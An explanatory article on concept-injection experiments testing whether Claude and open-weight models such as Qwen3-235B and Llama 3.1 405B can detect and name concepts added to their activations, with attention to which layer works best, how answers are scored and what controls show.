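# How the choice of layer affects Claude's detection of injected concepts

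## How a concept is injected into one layer and how the answer is scored

Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, can sometimes notice that a researcher has added a concept to its internal activations and name the concept. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* in October 2025. The choice of layer mattered a good deal. Claude Opus 4.1 did best when Lindsey added the concept about two thirds of the way through the network, where it succeeded in about 20% of trials.

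### Layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or line breaks. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes in these layers are called its activations. After the last layer, it converts the result into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

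Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out the picture of this process that researchers now commonly use. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream. A layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back. The reading notes *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2026) give the rule as a formula, which in simplified form is

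x′ = x + f(x)

where x is the stream before the layer, f(x) is the layer's output and x′ is the stream afterwards. Because layers add to the stream and do not replace it, a researcher can add a vector too. Every later layer then receives the sum, just as if an earlier layer had written the extra part.

Models differ in how many layers they have, so a layer's number means little without the total. Depth is the layer's number divided by that total. Layer 24, for example, is at 86% depth in one small model and 71% in another (*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, 2026). *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study co-authored by Lindsey, mostly uses layer 37 of the 62 in Google's open-weight model Gemma3-27B, which is 60% depth. For Claude, Lindsey gives only the approximate depth of the best layer.

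The direction that represents a concept can also change from one layer to the next. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) identified, at each layer, the direction that separates examples of a concept from counterexamples. Across the layers in which a concept takes shape, the cosine between the first and last directions averaged 0.285, which corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steering directions from distant layers were also close to perpendicular, except for one that represented a risk-taking persona.

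Some measurements show less turning. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), three of four vectors in Gemma-3 12B had pairwise cosines between 0.49 and 0.82, although they came from layers between 12 and 41. Two random vectors with as many dimensions would have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. How far a direction turns evidently depends on the concept and the model, and only Anthropic has the access to measure it in Claude.

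### From a word to a vector

To inject "bread", a researcher first needs a vector that represents bread. Lindsey obtained one by prompting the model with "Tell me about bread." and recording its activations at one token, the colon ending the label that opens the model's turn. At that point the model has processed the whole request but has written nothing.

Most of what the activations contain there has little to do with bread. They also reflect that someone has made a request, that the request is for information and that an answer comes next. To remove this shared part, Lindsey ran the same prompt with 100 baseline words, among them desks, gondolas, vinegar, justice and dewdrops. He averaged the activations for those words and subtracted the average:

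v = a(word) − mean(a(baseline))

Here a(word) is the recorded activation vector for the word, and v is the concept vector. To inject it, he multiplied v by a number, the injection strength, and added it to the residual stream h:

h′ = h + strength × v

Suppose a toy model has a residual stream of three numbers. If the prompt about bread gives (4, 1, 3) and the baseline prompts average (3, 1, 1), subtracting the average gives the concept vector (1, 0, 2). The second number is 0 because it was the same for bread as for the baseline average. Now suppose the model is reading an unrelated question and its stream at some token is (5, 2, −1).

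| Injection strength | What the researcher adds | Stream after the injection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 2) | (6, 2, 1) |
| 2 | (2, 0, 4) | (7, 2, 3) |
| 4 | (4, 0, 8) | (9, 2, 7) |
| 8 | (8, 0, 16) | (13, 2, 15) |

At strength 1 the bread part is a modest change, but at strength 8 it outweighs everything already there. Strength is relative to the vector's length, which can vary between layers, so the size of the change at strength 2 may differ from one layer to another.

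Lindsey justifies this simple method on the grounds that adding the vector at high enough strength makes the model's answers drift towards the word. He grants that a concept vector may carry other meanings for the model besides the intended one. He recorded this vector when the model was about to talk about bread, so it may include some readiness to say "bread" as well as the idea of bread.

### The trial

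Each trial is a short scripted conversation. The researcher tells the model that he studies language models, has access to its internals and can inject patterns, which he calls "thoughts", into its mind. He says he will do so on 50% of trials and that the rest will be controls. The script supplies "Ok." as the model's reply. The researcher then begins Trial 1 by asking, "Do you detect an injected thought?" and, if there is one, what it is about.

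The injection starts at the blank line just before "Trial 1" and continues at every later token, including those in the model's answer. It therefore covers the question but not the opening explanation.

Lindsey used 50 test words, none of them on the baseline list. Most name things (trumpets, volcanoes, milk) and a few are abstract (secrecy, peace). He tested nine released Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Opus 4.1, along with unreleased variants trained to avoid refusals. In each model he tried layers spaced roughly evenly from beginning to end, at strengths 1, 2, 4 and 8. He ran 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and strength, each with a test word drawn at random. Answers ran to 100 tokens, and he sampled them at temperature 1, where the model picks each token according to its own probabilities and can answer the same question differently each time.

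With only 50 trials, one answer changes the rate by two percentage points, and at a true rate of 20% the standard error is nearly six points. A difference of a few points between neighboring layers could easily be chance.

The wording of the prompt also matters. When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept, even at the best layer. The model might also claim to detect a thought because this is the easiest way to start talking about the injected concept. To address this, Lindsey used another variant that told the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 could then mention the injected concept either way, and it still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.

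### How Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers

Lindsey had another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4, grade each response by answering several yes-or-no questions about it. A trial counted as a success only if two of the answers were yes.

One of these questions was whether the response coherently described the model's thoughts or mental states. The grader had to answer no if the response was garbled or very repetitive, did not address the question, or invented context. It also had to answer no if the model denied having thoughts or being able to introspect, so a low coherence rate may partly reflect fluent refusals rather than gibberish.

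The other question was whether the response reports an injected thought and then correctly identifies it. A closely related concept counts as correct. The model has to report the thought before or as it names the concept. The trial fails if the first word of the response is the concept.

This rule exists because the injection continues while the model writes, and it pushes the model towards the injected word. If the model writes "amphitheaters" in the middle of an unrelated sentence, it can then detect that the word is out of place, so a later report of an injected thought might be based only on the text. A model that reports the thought before writing the word doesn't have that evidence.

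The table applies the rules to four answers that Lindsey quotes and to two further kinds of answer that his grading instructions cover.

| Injected concept | The answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Reports an injected thought, then says that it is about algorithms | Success |
| Ocean | Denies detecting a thought, then adds that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed" | Failure: the concept shows, but there is no detection |
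| Amphitheaters, at a later layer | Denies detecting a thought, lets the word slip, then says that this is odd and reports a thought | Failure: the concept came first |
| Dust, at high strength | Describes "a faint, almost insignificant speck of dust" | Failure: the model treats the concept as something it perceives |
| Any | Reports an injected thought but names something unrelated | Failure: detection without identification |
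| Any | States that it has no thoughts to examine | Failure: no detection, and incoherent under the rules |

Lindsey gave the grader examples of acceptable answers, including one in which the model finds itself "being drawn to the idea of" the word. This is a weaker claim than reporting an injected thought, and some of the successes may be of this weaker kind. The grader had to reject "Yes, I detect a" followed by the word, since this could mean that the model believes it is perceiving the object.

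The resulting figure is a joint score: the percentage of trials in which the model says it notices an injected thought (detection), names the right concept (identification) and gives a coherent response (coherence). Different behavior can produce the same score. If the model reports a thought in 10 of 50 trials at one layer and names the right concept in all 10, that layer scores 20%. If it reports a thought in 30 of 50 trials at another layer and names the right concept in 10 of them, that layer also scores 20%, although detection is three times as common.

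Identification is less surprising than detection because, as Macar and colleagues point out, a model can be expected to output "bread" when a researcher adds a bread vector at a late layer. But to answer the yes-or-no question correctly, the model has to register in some way that its internal state does not fit the context. Macar and colleagues therefore report a detection rate separately from an "introspection rate", which requires both detection and identification.

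Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, also separate the two, but they exclude garbled, off-topic and hallucinated answers from their detection rates, whereas Lindsey counts them as failures. If 25 of 50 answers are garbled and 10 of the other 25 report a thought, the detection rate is 40% by their method and 20% as a share of all trials. Percentages from different papers are therefore not directly comparable, especially at layers and strengths where many answers are garbled or off-topic.

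### What the score is meant to capture

Lindsey's scoring rules follow from his four criteria for introspective awareness. The model's description of its internal state must be accurate. It must be grounded, which means that a different state would have led to a different description. The state must influence the description internally, not through text that the model has already written. The description must also come from a metacognitive representation, an internal representation of the fact that the model is in that state. A model that starts a sentence with "I am thinking about" and then says "love" because the injection made that word more likely does not meet this last criterion. The injection tests for grounding, correct identification tests for accuracy, and the rule about word order tests for internality. Lindsey acknowledges that he did not show the fourth criterion directly. His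 evidence is indirect, because being more likely to say "bread" does not by itself enable a model to answer whether anything unusual is going on.

### One layer for both steps

The layer enters the procedure twice, once when the researcher records the activations and once when he adds the vector. Lindsey used the same layer for both. With the layer L written out, the two formulas become

v(L) = a(word, L) − mean(a(baseline, L))

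h′(L) = h(L) + strength × v(L)

A trial at 40% depth uses a bread vector taken from 40% depth, while a trial at 70% depth uses one taken from 70% depth, which may point in a rather different direction. Moving the injection to another layer therefore changes both the vector Lindsey adds and where he adds it. He notes that if one layer works better than another, the reason may be where the model represents concepts, how it processes them afterwards, or both.

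## What the layer sweeps on Claude showed

In Lindsey's trials at injection strength 2, Claude Opus 4.1 detected injected concepts about 20% of the time at the best layer, two thirds of the way through the network. Strength 4 worked about equally well. The model typically reported no injected thought at low strengths, and at high strengths it became absorbed in the concept or wrote garbled text.

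When the concept was injected past the best layer, Opus 4.1 sometimes mentioned it without recognizing an injected thought, or recognized one only after writing the word, as in the answer about amphitheaters. The grading rules count both as failures, so a low score at a late layer doesn't mean the vector had no effect.

Lindsey plots the success rates at the other layers but does not give the numbers in his text. He calls the peak sharp, which implies clearly lower rates on either side. The news site Dataconomy wrote that the effect disappeared completely when the concept was injected too early or too late, but Lindsey's text does not make that claim.

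Anthropic has not disclosed the number of the best layer or how many layers Opus 4.1 has, so two thirds of the way through could mean layer 40 of 60 or layer 80 of 120. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, a post about repeating the experiment on an open-weight model, points out that Anthropic does not disclose the model's size either. Lindsey tested layers at intervals, so the true best layer may lie between two that he tried.

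The main curve also uses a strength of 2 at every layer, which may be close to ideal at some layers and too weak or too strong at others. A curve that used the best strength for each layer might be flatter.

### How precise the 20% figure is

Twenty percent of 50 trials is 10 successes. The calculations here are not Lindsey's. They use the Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate the range of true rates that fits an observed rate:

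(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of trials and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The table gives the result for 10 successes and, for comparison, for three lower counts that another layer might have produced.

| Successes in 50 trials | Observed rate | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 7% |
| 2 | 4% | 1% to 13% |
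| 5 | 10% | 4% to 21% |
| 10 | 20% | 11% to 33% |

If a neighboring layer had 5 successes, chance could easily explain the difference from the best layer's 10 (p = 0.26 by Fisher's exact test, which compares two counts). If it had only 2, chance would be a less likely explanation (p = 0.03). The data can therefore separate the best layer from layers where the model almost always failed, but cannot rank layers with similar success rates.

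The 20% figure is also probably somewhat too high, because Lindsey tried many combinations of layer and strength and reported the best one. If four combinations all had a true rate of 15%, their observed rates would differ by chance, and the highest would average just over 20%.

Fresh trials at the chosen layer and strength would remove this bias. The prompt variant that let the model name a concept either way comes close to such a test. Its wording is slightly different and Lindsey does not state the layer, but the 18% success rate (95% interval 10% to 31%) suggests that selection did not create most of the effect.

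### False alarms and a tendency to say "yes"

When Lindsey injected nothing, he observed no false positives over 100 trials in any of the released Claude models. The true rate could still be above zero, since a model with a 3% rate would have about a 5% chance of producing none in 100 trials. But random claims are unlikely to explain the successes, especially since a lucky claim would also have to name the right word. Trials without an injection have no injection layer, so the same baseline applies to every layer in the sweep.

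An injection might also make the model more inclined to say "yes" to anything, or less confident in saying "no". To test this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 twenty unrelated questions whose correct answer is no. Half were factual, such as whether penguins live at the North Pole, and half were about the model, such as whether it gets tired. The model did not say "yes" more often. At high strengths, but not at strength 2, it gave incoherent answers that were neither yes nor no.

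This control rules out a strong general bias towards "yes", but it is less informative about a weak one because most of the questions have obvious answers. A weak bias might not change the model's answer about penguins but could change its answer to an unfamiliar question about injected thoughts. The injection also makes the concept easier to name, so a false "yes" followed by the injected word could be counted as a success. Lindsey describes how the answers to these questions changed with injection strength but not whether they changed with layer, so the control does not show whether any such bias varies by layer. Other researchers have since run stricter controls on open-weight models.

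The results from the prompt that asks only about "anything unusual" call for some caution. With this prompt, injection at the best layer raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but hardly any of the answers suggested that the model had noticed the concept. In most of the additional "yes" answers, the model might have detected something without identifying it, or just been more inclined to agree. Dataconomy incorrectly reported the 42% as a success rate.

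### Results from a single setting

Lindsey ran some of his tests on Opus 4.1 only at the best layer, so they cannot show whether the layer matters. One tested the "anything unusual" prompt. Another compared five categories of concept: famous people, countries, concrete nouns, abstract nouns and verbs. He made 50 vectors for each category and injected them at strength 2. Abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal" worked best, although the model had some success in every category.

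He had found that layer with a list made up mostly of concrete things. If verbs or countries do better at another layer, a comparison at this one understates how well the model can detect them. Individual concepts may also have sharp peaks at different layers, which would make a curve averaged over concepts broader than the curve for any one of them.

Lindsey also reports results for vectors that do not represent a chosen concept, again without a breakdown by layer. Random vectors produced no detections until he made them as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and then the model reported a thought in 9 of 100 trials. Reversed concept vectors worked about as well as ordinary ones at strength 4. In both cases, the words the model named had no clear pattern. Opus 4.1 can thus report a thought when there is no correct concept to name. The joint score excludes such cases, so its best layer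 could differ from the best layer for detection alone.

### Other Claude models

The nine released models were Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 3.7, the newer version of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5, Opus 3, Sonnet 3 and Haiku 3. Success usually peaked in the second half of the network, but the peak was not always as sharp as in Opus 4.1.

To compare the models, Lindsey used each one's best combination of layer and strength. Opus 4 and 4.1 did clearly better than the rest, both at about 20%. Among the others, more capable models did not consistently do better.

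For the weaker models, this method leaves it uncertain whether there is a peak at all. Suppose a model has a true success rate of 1% at every layer and strength, and a researcher tests ten layers at four strengths, with 50 trials for each of the 40 combinations. There is about a 98% chance that at least one combination will reach 4% or more. The curve would then have a highest point even though no layer was better than any other. A low, broad or irregular peak in a weaker model is therefore poor evidence about where that model detects concepts.

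Post-training, the training that follows a model's initial learning from text, also affected the results. Some older released models were reluctant to take part, and the variants trained to avoid refusals did better. But some of these variants often claimed to detect thoughts when Lindsey had injected nothing, so he subtracted each model's false-positive rate from its success rate. Several base models, which have had no post-training, had fairly high false-positive rates, and none scored above zero after the subtraction. He concludes that post-training is key to eliciting the ability, though he cannot tell whether differences among the post-trained models come from post-training or from earlier training.

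Anthropic has since assessed much newer models than these nine, including Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. No layer sweep of concept injection on a later Claude model is known, although Anthropic's system cards or unpublished research may contain one. Outsiders cannot run one because they have no access to Claude's activations. *LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026), a review of a year of research on concept injection, similarly says that only the leading companies can directly test the most plausible candidates for introspection.

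Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a set of internal patterns in Claude, each linked to a word, and calls this set the J-space. When someone asks Claude what it is thinking about, it can report what these patterns represent better than it can report its other internal activity. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache place the J-space in a band of intermediate layers. This makes it plausible that a concept injected near the final layers would be harder to report, but it doesn't show how often Claude would detect a concept injected at each layer.

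### Distinguishing an injected thought from text

A model might report an injected concept because it mistakes it for something it has read. Lindsey tested this by giving the model a sentence, such as one about an old clock ticking, and injecting an unrelated word like "bread" at the sentence's tokens. He asked the model what word it thought about when it read the line in one version of the prompt, and to repeat the line in the other.

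For the first version, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the word most closely related to the answer from a list of ten that included the injected word, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time. For the second version, the answer had to contain the sentence word for word. Lindsey used 50 pairs of sentences and words, at strengths from 1 to 16.

At intermediate strengths and within a certain range of layers, Opus 4.1 could do both. It performed best at the same layer as in the main experiment, about two thirds of the way through the model. Every model that Lindsey tested did well above chance at its own best layer and strength, with Opus 4 and 4.1 again doing best. The wording of the prompt mattered here too, and the Opus models did substantially worse without the words "Answer immediately".

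This supports the location of the peak, because it comes from separate trials with a different measure of success. It is weaker evidence about detection. The model only had to name a word, not decide whether anything unusual was going on, and an impulse to say "bread" would be enough. Lindsey takes the shared peak as a sign of common underlying mechanisms. But he used the same concept vectors in both experiments, so the vectors from that layer may simply represent their concepts best.

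### Accepting a prefilled word as intended

Lindsey's next experiment suggests that the quality of the vectors doesn't explain everything. He again asked the model what word came to mind, but this time he wrote its answer himself, a practice called prefilling. He chose a random word, such as "bread", then asked the model whether it had meant to say that or it was an accident. Normally the model says it was an accident.

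Lindsey then injected the vector for "bread" at the tokens of the sentence, before the prefilled answer. Opus 4.1 more often claimed that it had meant to say the word, and sometimes invented a reason why bread had come to mind. To control for the presence of an injection, Lindsey also injected an unrelated word. Injecting the "bread" vector only at the later question, which asked whether the answer was an accident, did not have a similar effect. The model's answer to that question evidently depends on its activations from before the prefilled word.

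The injection worked best at a layer slightly past the halfway point of Opus 4.1. It was not effective at the layer two thirds of the way through, which had been best in the other two experiments.

The prefill experiment is unusually easy to compare with the thought-versus-text experiment because Lindsey used the same sentences, concept vectors and opening prompt in both, and injected the vector at the tokens of the sentence each time. The model's task afterwards was different. It had to name a word in the thought-versus-text experiment and judge whether a word was its own in the prefill experiment. If the vectors from two thirds of the way through the model were better for every purpose, they should have worked in the prefill experiment as well.

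Lindsey therefore infers that Claude uses different mechanisms in different contexts. The failure at the two-thirds layer is stronger evidence for this than the difference between the two best layers, because the exact position of a peak is uncertain with 50 pairs per setting. The two-thirds layer may fail because the process that compares the word with the model's earlier activations reads them at a layer before that point, so a vector added there is too late to affect the comparison.

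### Thinking about a word without writing it

In his last experiment, which involved no injection, Lindsey told the model to write a given sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". At each layer, he then measured the cosine similarity between the activations on the sentence's tokens and the vector for that word.

All the models represented the word more strongly when Lindsey told them to think about it than when he told them not to. The gap between the two instructions typically appeared in the latter half of the network and shrank towards the end. In Opus 4.1 the word's representation fell back to the baseline by the final layer, while in the Claude 3 models it stayed above the baseline. Lindsey suggests that the representation still pushed the older models somewhat towards saying the word, but did not do so in Opus 4.1.

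The best layer for detecting an injected concept is therefore in the same half of the network where Claude tends to represent a word it is thinking about but not writing. This overlap is only loose evidence of a connection. Lindsey expects the mechanisms Claude uses to follow an instruction to think about a word to be very different from those in the injection experiments, and notes that following the instruction may not require introspective awareness at all.

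## Layer sweeps and controls in open-weight models

Researchers outside Anthropic have repeated Lindsey's experiment on open-weight models, whose parameters are public. In the largest such study, detection worked best at much earlier layers than in Claude, about a third of the way through Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and a quarter of the way through Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen named the right concept most often at a much later layer.

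### A sweep with 821 concepts

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection* (also released as *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*), added 771 English nouns to Lindsey's 50 test words. They kept his prompt and his method for making and adding concept vectors. In Qwen they tested every fifth layer from 20 to 90 at five strengths, and in Llama every tenth layer from 20 to 90, with four strengths in the main analysis. They collected one answer for each combination of concept, layer and strength, for a total of 61,575 answers from Qwen and 26,272 from Llama. This gave them 4,105 answers for each Qwen layer, or 821 at each strength, compared with Lindsey's 50 for each layer and strength.

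Qwen3-235B has 94 layers and Llama 3.1 405B has 126, so the sweep runs from 21% to 96% depth in Qwen but only from 16% to 71% in Llama. Layer 84, two thirds of the way through Llama, is between the last two layers tested.

Qwen reported an injected thought most often with the injection at layer 30 (32% depth), in 53.9% of counted answers. It named the right concept most often at layer 70 (74% depth), in 13.9%. Llama did best on both measures at layer 30 (24% depth), with 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model reported an injected thought when there was no injection.

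These curves are not directly comparable with Claude's. Lindsey's joint score requires both detection and the right concept, so the closest match is the curve for correct identification. In Qwen that curve peaks at 74% depth, not far from Claude's peak at two thirds. Comparing Claude's peak with Qwen's detection peak makes the two models look more different than they may be. Llama does differ from Claude, because its identification curve peaks early.

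Lederman and Mahowald also average over several strengths, whereas Lindsey's main curve uses only strength 2. A layer that works well at one strength and badly at the others will have a mediocre average.

The scoring of incoherent answers probably matters more. Lindsey counts them as failures, while Lederman and Mahowald leave them out. Qwen's coherence drops sharply at layers 65 to 75, where its identification rate peaks, so Lindsey's scoring might put the peak at a different layer.

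### When the injection stops before the answer

Lindsey kept injecting the concept while the model wrote its answer. To find out how much this matters, Lederman and Mahowald ran Qwen again with the injection switched off before the answer began.

Detection barely changed, with no significant difference at layers 20, 45, 60 and 75 and only small differences at the other layers. This is not very surprising, because the injection still covered the question, and the first token of many answers already determines whether the model reports a thought.

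Once the injection stopped, Qwen mentioned the concept about as often as before if the injection had been at layers 20 to 40, but significantly less often if it had been at layers 50 to 90. Lederman and Mahowald counted mentions by searching the answers for the word itself, because their grading model, Claude 3 Haiku, was sometimes too lenient when judging guesses.

Much of Qwen's success in naming concepts at late layers therefore seems to come from the injection continuing to push it towards the word. The same could be true of Claude, because Lindsey's rule about word order doesn't prevent the injection from helping after the model has reported a thought. Claude's joint score may peak late partly because late injections are good at making it say the word. Repeating the sweep on Claude with the injection switched off before the answer would test this.

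Qwen's wrong guesses suggest that it often detects an injection without being able to identify the concept. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 (75%) were "apple", and at layers 20 to 35 and strengths 5 and 6 the share was above 85%. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, but made up only 21% of the total. If a model had partial access to the concept, we would expect its wrong guesses to be related to the injected word, so it would guess "apple" more often for "cherry" than for "lawyer".

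Correct guesses also came later in the answer. In Qwen, wrong guesses came after about 12 words, while correct ones came after about 15 words with injection at layer 20 and about 43 with injection at layer 35. Lederman and Mahowald take this to mean that the model falls back on "apple" unless the injection is strong enough to push it towards something else.

There is some evidence that a model can identify an injected concept after the injection has stopped. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into an earlier part of the context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and found that it could still identify which concept they had used. Lederman and Mahowald accept that the information persists but argue that the model may be using it without recognizing it as an injected thought.

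### Asking an injected model about another model

A model could also report an injected thought without any access to its own activations. Suppose the injection makes it expect text about bread. Neither the prompt nor the scripted "Ok." that the model seems to have written mentions bread. This text is therefore unexpected, and the model may infer from this that someone has injected a thought. Lederman and Mahowald call this probability matching.

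One control tested whether the injected model judges only by how odd the text looks. The model read a transcript of the experiment with "another AI model" and was asked whether the researcher had injected a thought into that other model, which was fictional and had said only "Ok." If it does judge only by oddness, it should say yes about as often as when the question is about itself.

At many layers, the injected model also attributed an injection to the other model. In Qwen, the rate of these attributions rose steeply at layers 65 to 75, and at the highest strengths it exceeded the rate for the model itself. Without an injection, both rates were zero. The injected model had no evidence about the other model, so its answers about that model at these layers must come from the injection's effect on its own processing, and they are wrong. This makes it hard to treat its answers about itself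 at the same layers as introspection.

At earlier layers, however, Qwen reported its own injection more often than the other model's, by 51 percentage points at layer 25 with strength 6 and by 46 points at layer 30 with strength 5. In Llama the gap peaked at about 15 points, at layer 40. In the first version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald took this gap as evidence of "direct access" to internal states. They placed this access 25–35% of the way through the model and contrasted that with two thirds of the way for Claude.

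They later lost confidence in this reading. The prompt about another model contained a whole transcript, which made it much longer than the original, so they wrote equally long prompts that presented the conversation as the model's own. With these prompts, Qwen's detection rate at early layers also fell, to about the same level as with the prompt about another model. The gap was apparently caused by the length of the prompt, not by whose injection the question was about. One of the long prompts asked whether the model detected a thought "now", based on its "current internals", so the others' focus on a past conversation doesn't easily explain the drop.

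The revision removes the main reason for locating direct access at 25–35% depth, and it also affects the detection peak. Qwen was most likely to attribute an injection to another model at layer 70, and the long prompts about Qwen itself gave similar results. With a long prompt, Qwen's best layer for detection may therefore be near 74% depth rather than 32%. The best layer depends on both the model and the prompt, and Lindsey's main curve for Claude comes from a single short prompt.

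### The remaining evidence for direct access

Lederman and Mahowald still have some evidence that Qwen does more than judge the text. They wrote a short prompt with two named speakers, Qwen and "Chat", and asked Qwen to detect thoughts injected into Chat. Qwen attributed injections to the other speaker far more often than with the long prompt, but often still significantly less often than to itself. This favors direct access, but they draw no firm conclusion because the "chat" role was new to Qwen in this format and earlier results had shown that the size of the gap depends heavily on wording.

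In another test they replaced the scripted "Ok." with the name of a concept, such as "Blood." If the models relied only on the text, this odd reply should have been enough to make them report an injected thought. Without an injection, neither model ever reported one in itself, although they sometimes concluded that another model had received one. With an injection, mentioning the concept in advance should have reduced detection by making the text less odd. It helped the models name the concept but did not reduce their reports of an injected thought.

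They also checked whether injection makes Qwen accept any strange claim in the same format. They told it that on half the trials they could give it the sensation of having hands, then asked whether it had hands it could feel. Similar prompts were about touching things, seeing images and seeing the user's face. At layers 20 to 30, injection made Qwen somewhat more likely to agree with these claims, but the increase was smaller than for the question about injected thoughts.

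In one control, Qwen was asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. It always said no without an injection, but with one it said yes in up to 12–16% of answers, compared with 30–60% when asked about injected thoughts of its own. A general tendency to say yes therefore cannot explain most of the reports.

But the "yes" answers about the cow peaked at layer 30 and declined at later layers, as detection did. The bias evidently varies by layer, and it may affect the shape of the detection curve as well as its height. Lederman and Mahowald also asked 20 unrelated questions like Lindsey's and found little increase in "yes" answers on most of them, so they needed a question in the same format as the experiment to reveal the bias.

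### Best layers in different models

The table compares these results with Claude's and with the layers that Macar and colleagues used in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. Except for Claude's, depths are calculated from each model's published number of layers.

| Model | Layer | Depth | Status of the layer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Not disclosed | About 67% | Best for the joint score | Lindsey |
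| Gemma3-27B | 37 of 62 | 60% | Best for detection with correct identification | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* |
| Qwen3-235B | 30 of 94 | 32% | Best for detection | Lederman and Mahowald |
| Qwen3-235B | 70 of 94 | 74% | Best for correct identification | Lederman and Mahowald |
| Qwen3-235B | 75 of 94 | 80% | Setting used, not reported as best | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* |
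| Llama 3.1 405B | 30 of 126 | 24% | Best for detection and for correct identification | Lederman and Mahowald |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 25 of 64 | 39% | Setting used, not reported as best | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* |

On measures that require identifying the right concept, Claude, Gemma and Qwen all do best between 60% and 74% depth. Three models are too few to establish a rule, and Llama does not fit the pattern.

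Llama is also the model on which researchers disagree most. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no success under Lindsey's strict criteria, including in a sweep over layers 70, 90 and 100 (56%, 71% and 79% depth). These layers would be sensible choices if Llama resembled Claude, but they are much deeper than the layer where Lederman and Mahowald had their best results. The choice of layers may therefore explain part of the disagreement, along with the stricter scoring.

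### Injected thoughts and other anomalies

A model that reliably detects injections might only be detecting that something is unusual. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Introspect?* by adding "gaslight" trials, in which nothing was injected but the prompt pushed the model towards a concept with lines such as "You are obsessed with" followed by the word.

When Gemma3-27B could choose only between an injected thought and nothing, it reported an injection in 11% of trials with a real injection and 49% of gaslight trials. It never reported one in ordinary control trials, so it looked perfectly reliable by the usual measure of false positives. The researchers then added a manipulated prompt as a third possible answer. With one version of this prompt, Llama 3.1 70B attributed real injections to an injected thought 40% of the time and to a manipulated prompt 38% of the time.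 None of the models could reliably distinguish injected thoughts from manipulated prompts.

The best layers in this study were very early. When there were two possible answers, they were layer 2 of 80 in Llama 3.1 70B, layer 4 of 64 in Qwen3-32B and layer 8 of 62 in Gemma3-27B, all within the first 13% of the network. Gemma's best layer in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* was layer 37. Singh and colleagues scored the models on distinguishing types of trial rather than naming the concept, and recorded their vectors at the noun in the prompt rather than at its end. They also searched only up to layer 31 in Qwen3-32B, so they could not have found a peak in the second half of that network.

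The way vectors were scaled probably favors early layers in some of these results. For every model except Gemma, Singh and colleagues scaled each vector to length 1 before multiplying it by the strength. The residual stream usually grows longer from layer to layer, so a vector of fixed length is a much larger relative change at layer 2 than at layer 60. Lindsey kept each vector's original length, as did Lederman and Mahowald.

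*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) also used vectors of fixed length, in the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Injection at the first layer (layer 0) appeared to give 97% accuracy in detecting an injected thought. But it raised the model's score for "yes" relative to "no" by 3.22 on factual questions whose answer was no, almost the same as the 3.19 increase on the question about injection. The two shifts had a correlation of 0.999 across all the layers and strengths tested.

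Llama was then given tasks that a general tendency to say "yes" could not solve. When asked which of ten sentences contained the injection, it was right up to 88% of the time at layer 2, compared with 10% for guessing. It also identified which of two sentences had the stronger injection, with up to 83% accuracy at layer 3. Beyond layer 8 it did no better than chance at finding the sentence, and beyond layer 10 it could not compare strengths. A small model can evidently use information about an injection, but only when the injection is in an early layer, and neither task requires identifying the concept.

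*Introspection or entropy?*, a post about 14 open-weight models, offers a more general explanation for the "yes" answers. Injection tends to make models less certain, so the gap between their scores for "yes" and "no" shrinks. Questions with obvious answers, such as whether the Earth is flat, can hide this shrinking gap. If the score for "yes" starts 10 points below "no" and rises by 5, the probability of "yes" goes from 0.005% to 0.7%, and counting answers, as Lindsey's control for Claude did, will probably show no change. If it starts 4 points below, the same rise takes the probability from 2% to 73%.

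The author injected concepts at seven depths, from 14% to 100% of the way through each model. In many of the models, the shift towards "yes" rose and fell at the same depths for questions about injection as for factual questions. The difference between the two shifts averaged close to zero across the models, though it was large in some, in one direction or the other. When asked about "oceans", the models were also no more likely to say yes if the injected concept was oceans than if it was something unrelated.

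In a comment on *Introspection or entropy?*, a researcher objects that the injection stayed on while the models answered, which makes it hard to tell whether a model identified the concept or the injection just made it more likely to say the word. The researcher's team switches the injection off earlier and still finds that the model can identify the concept. The objection applies more to how the models name concepts than to why they say "yes", since Lederman and Mahowald found that detection hardly depends on injection during the answer.

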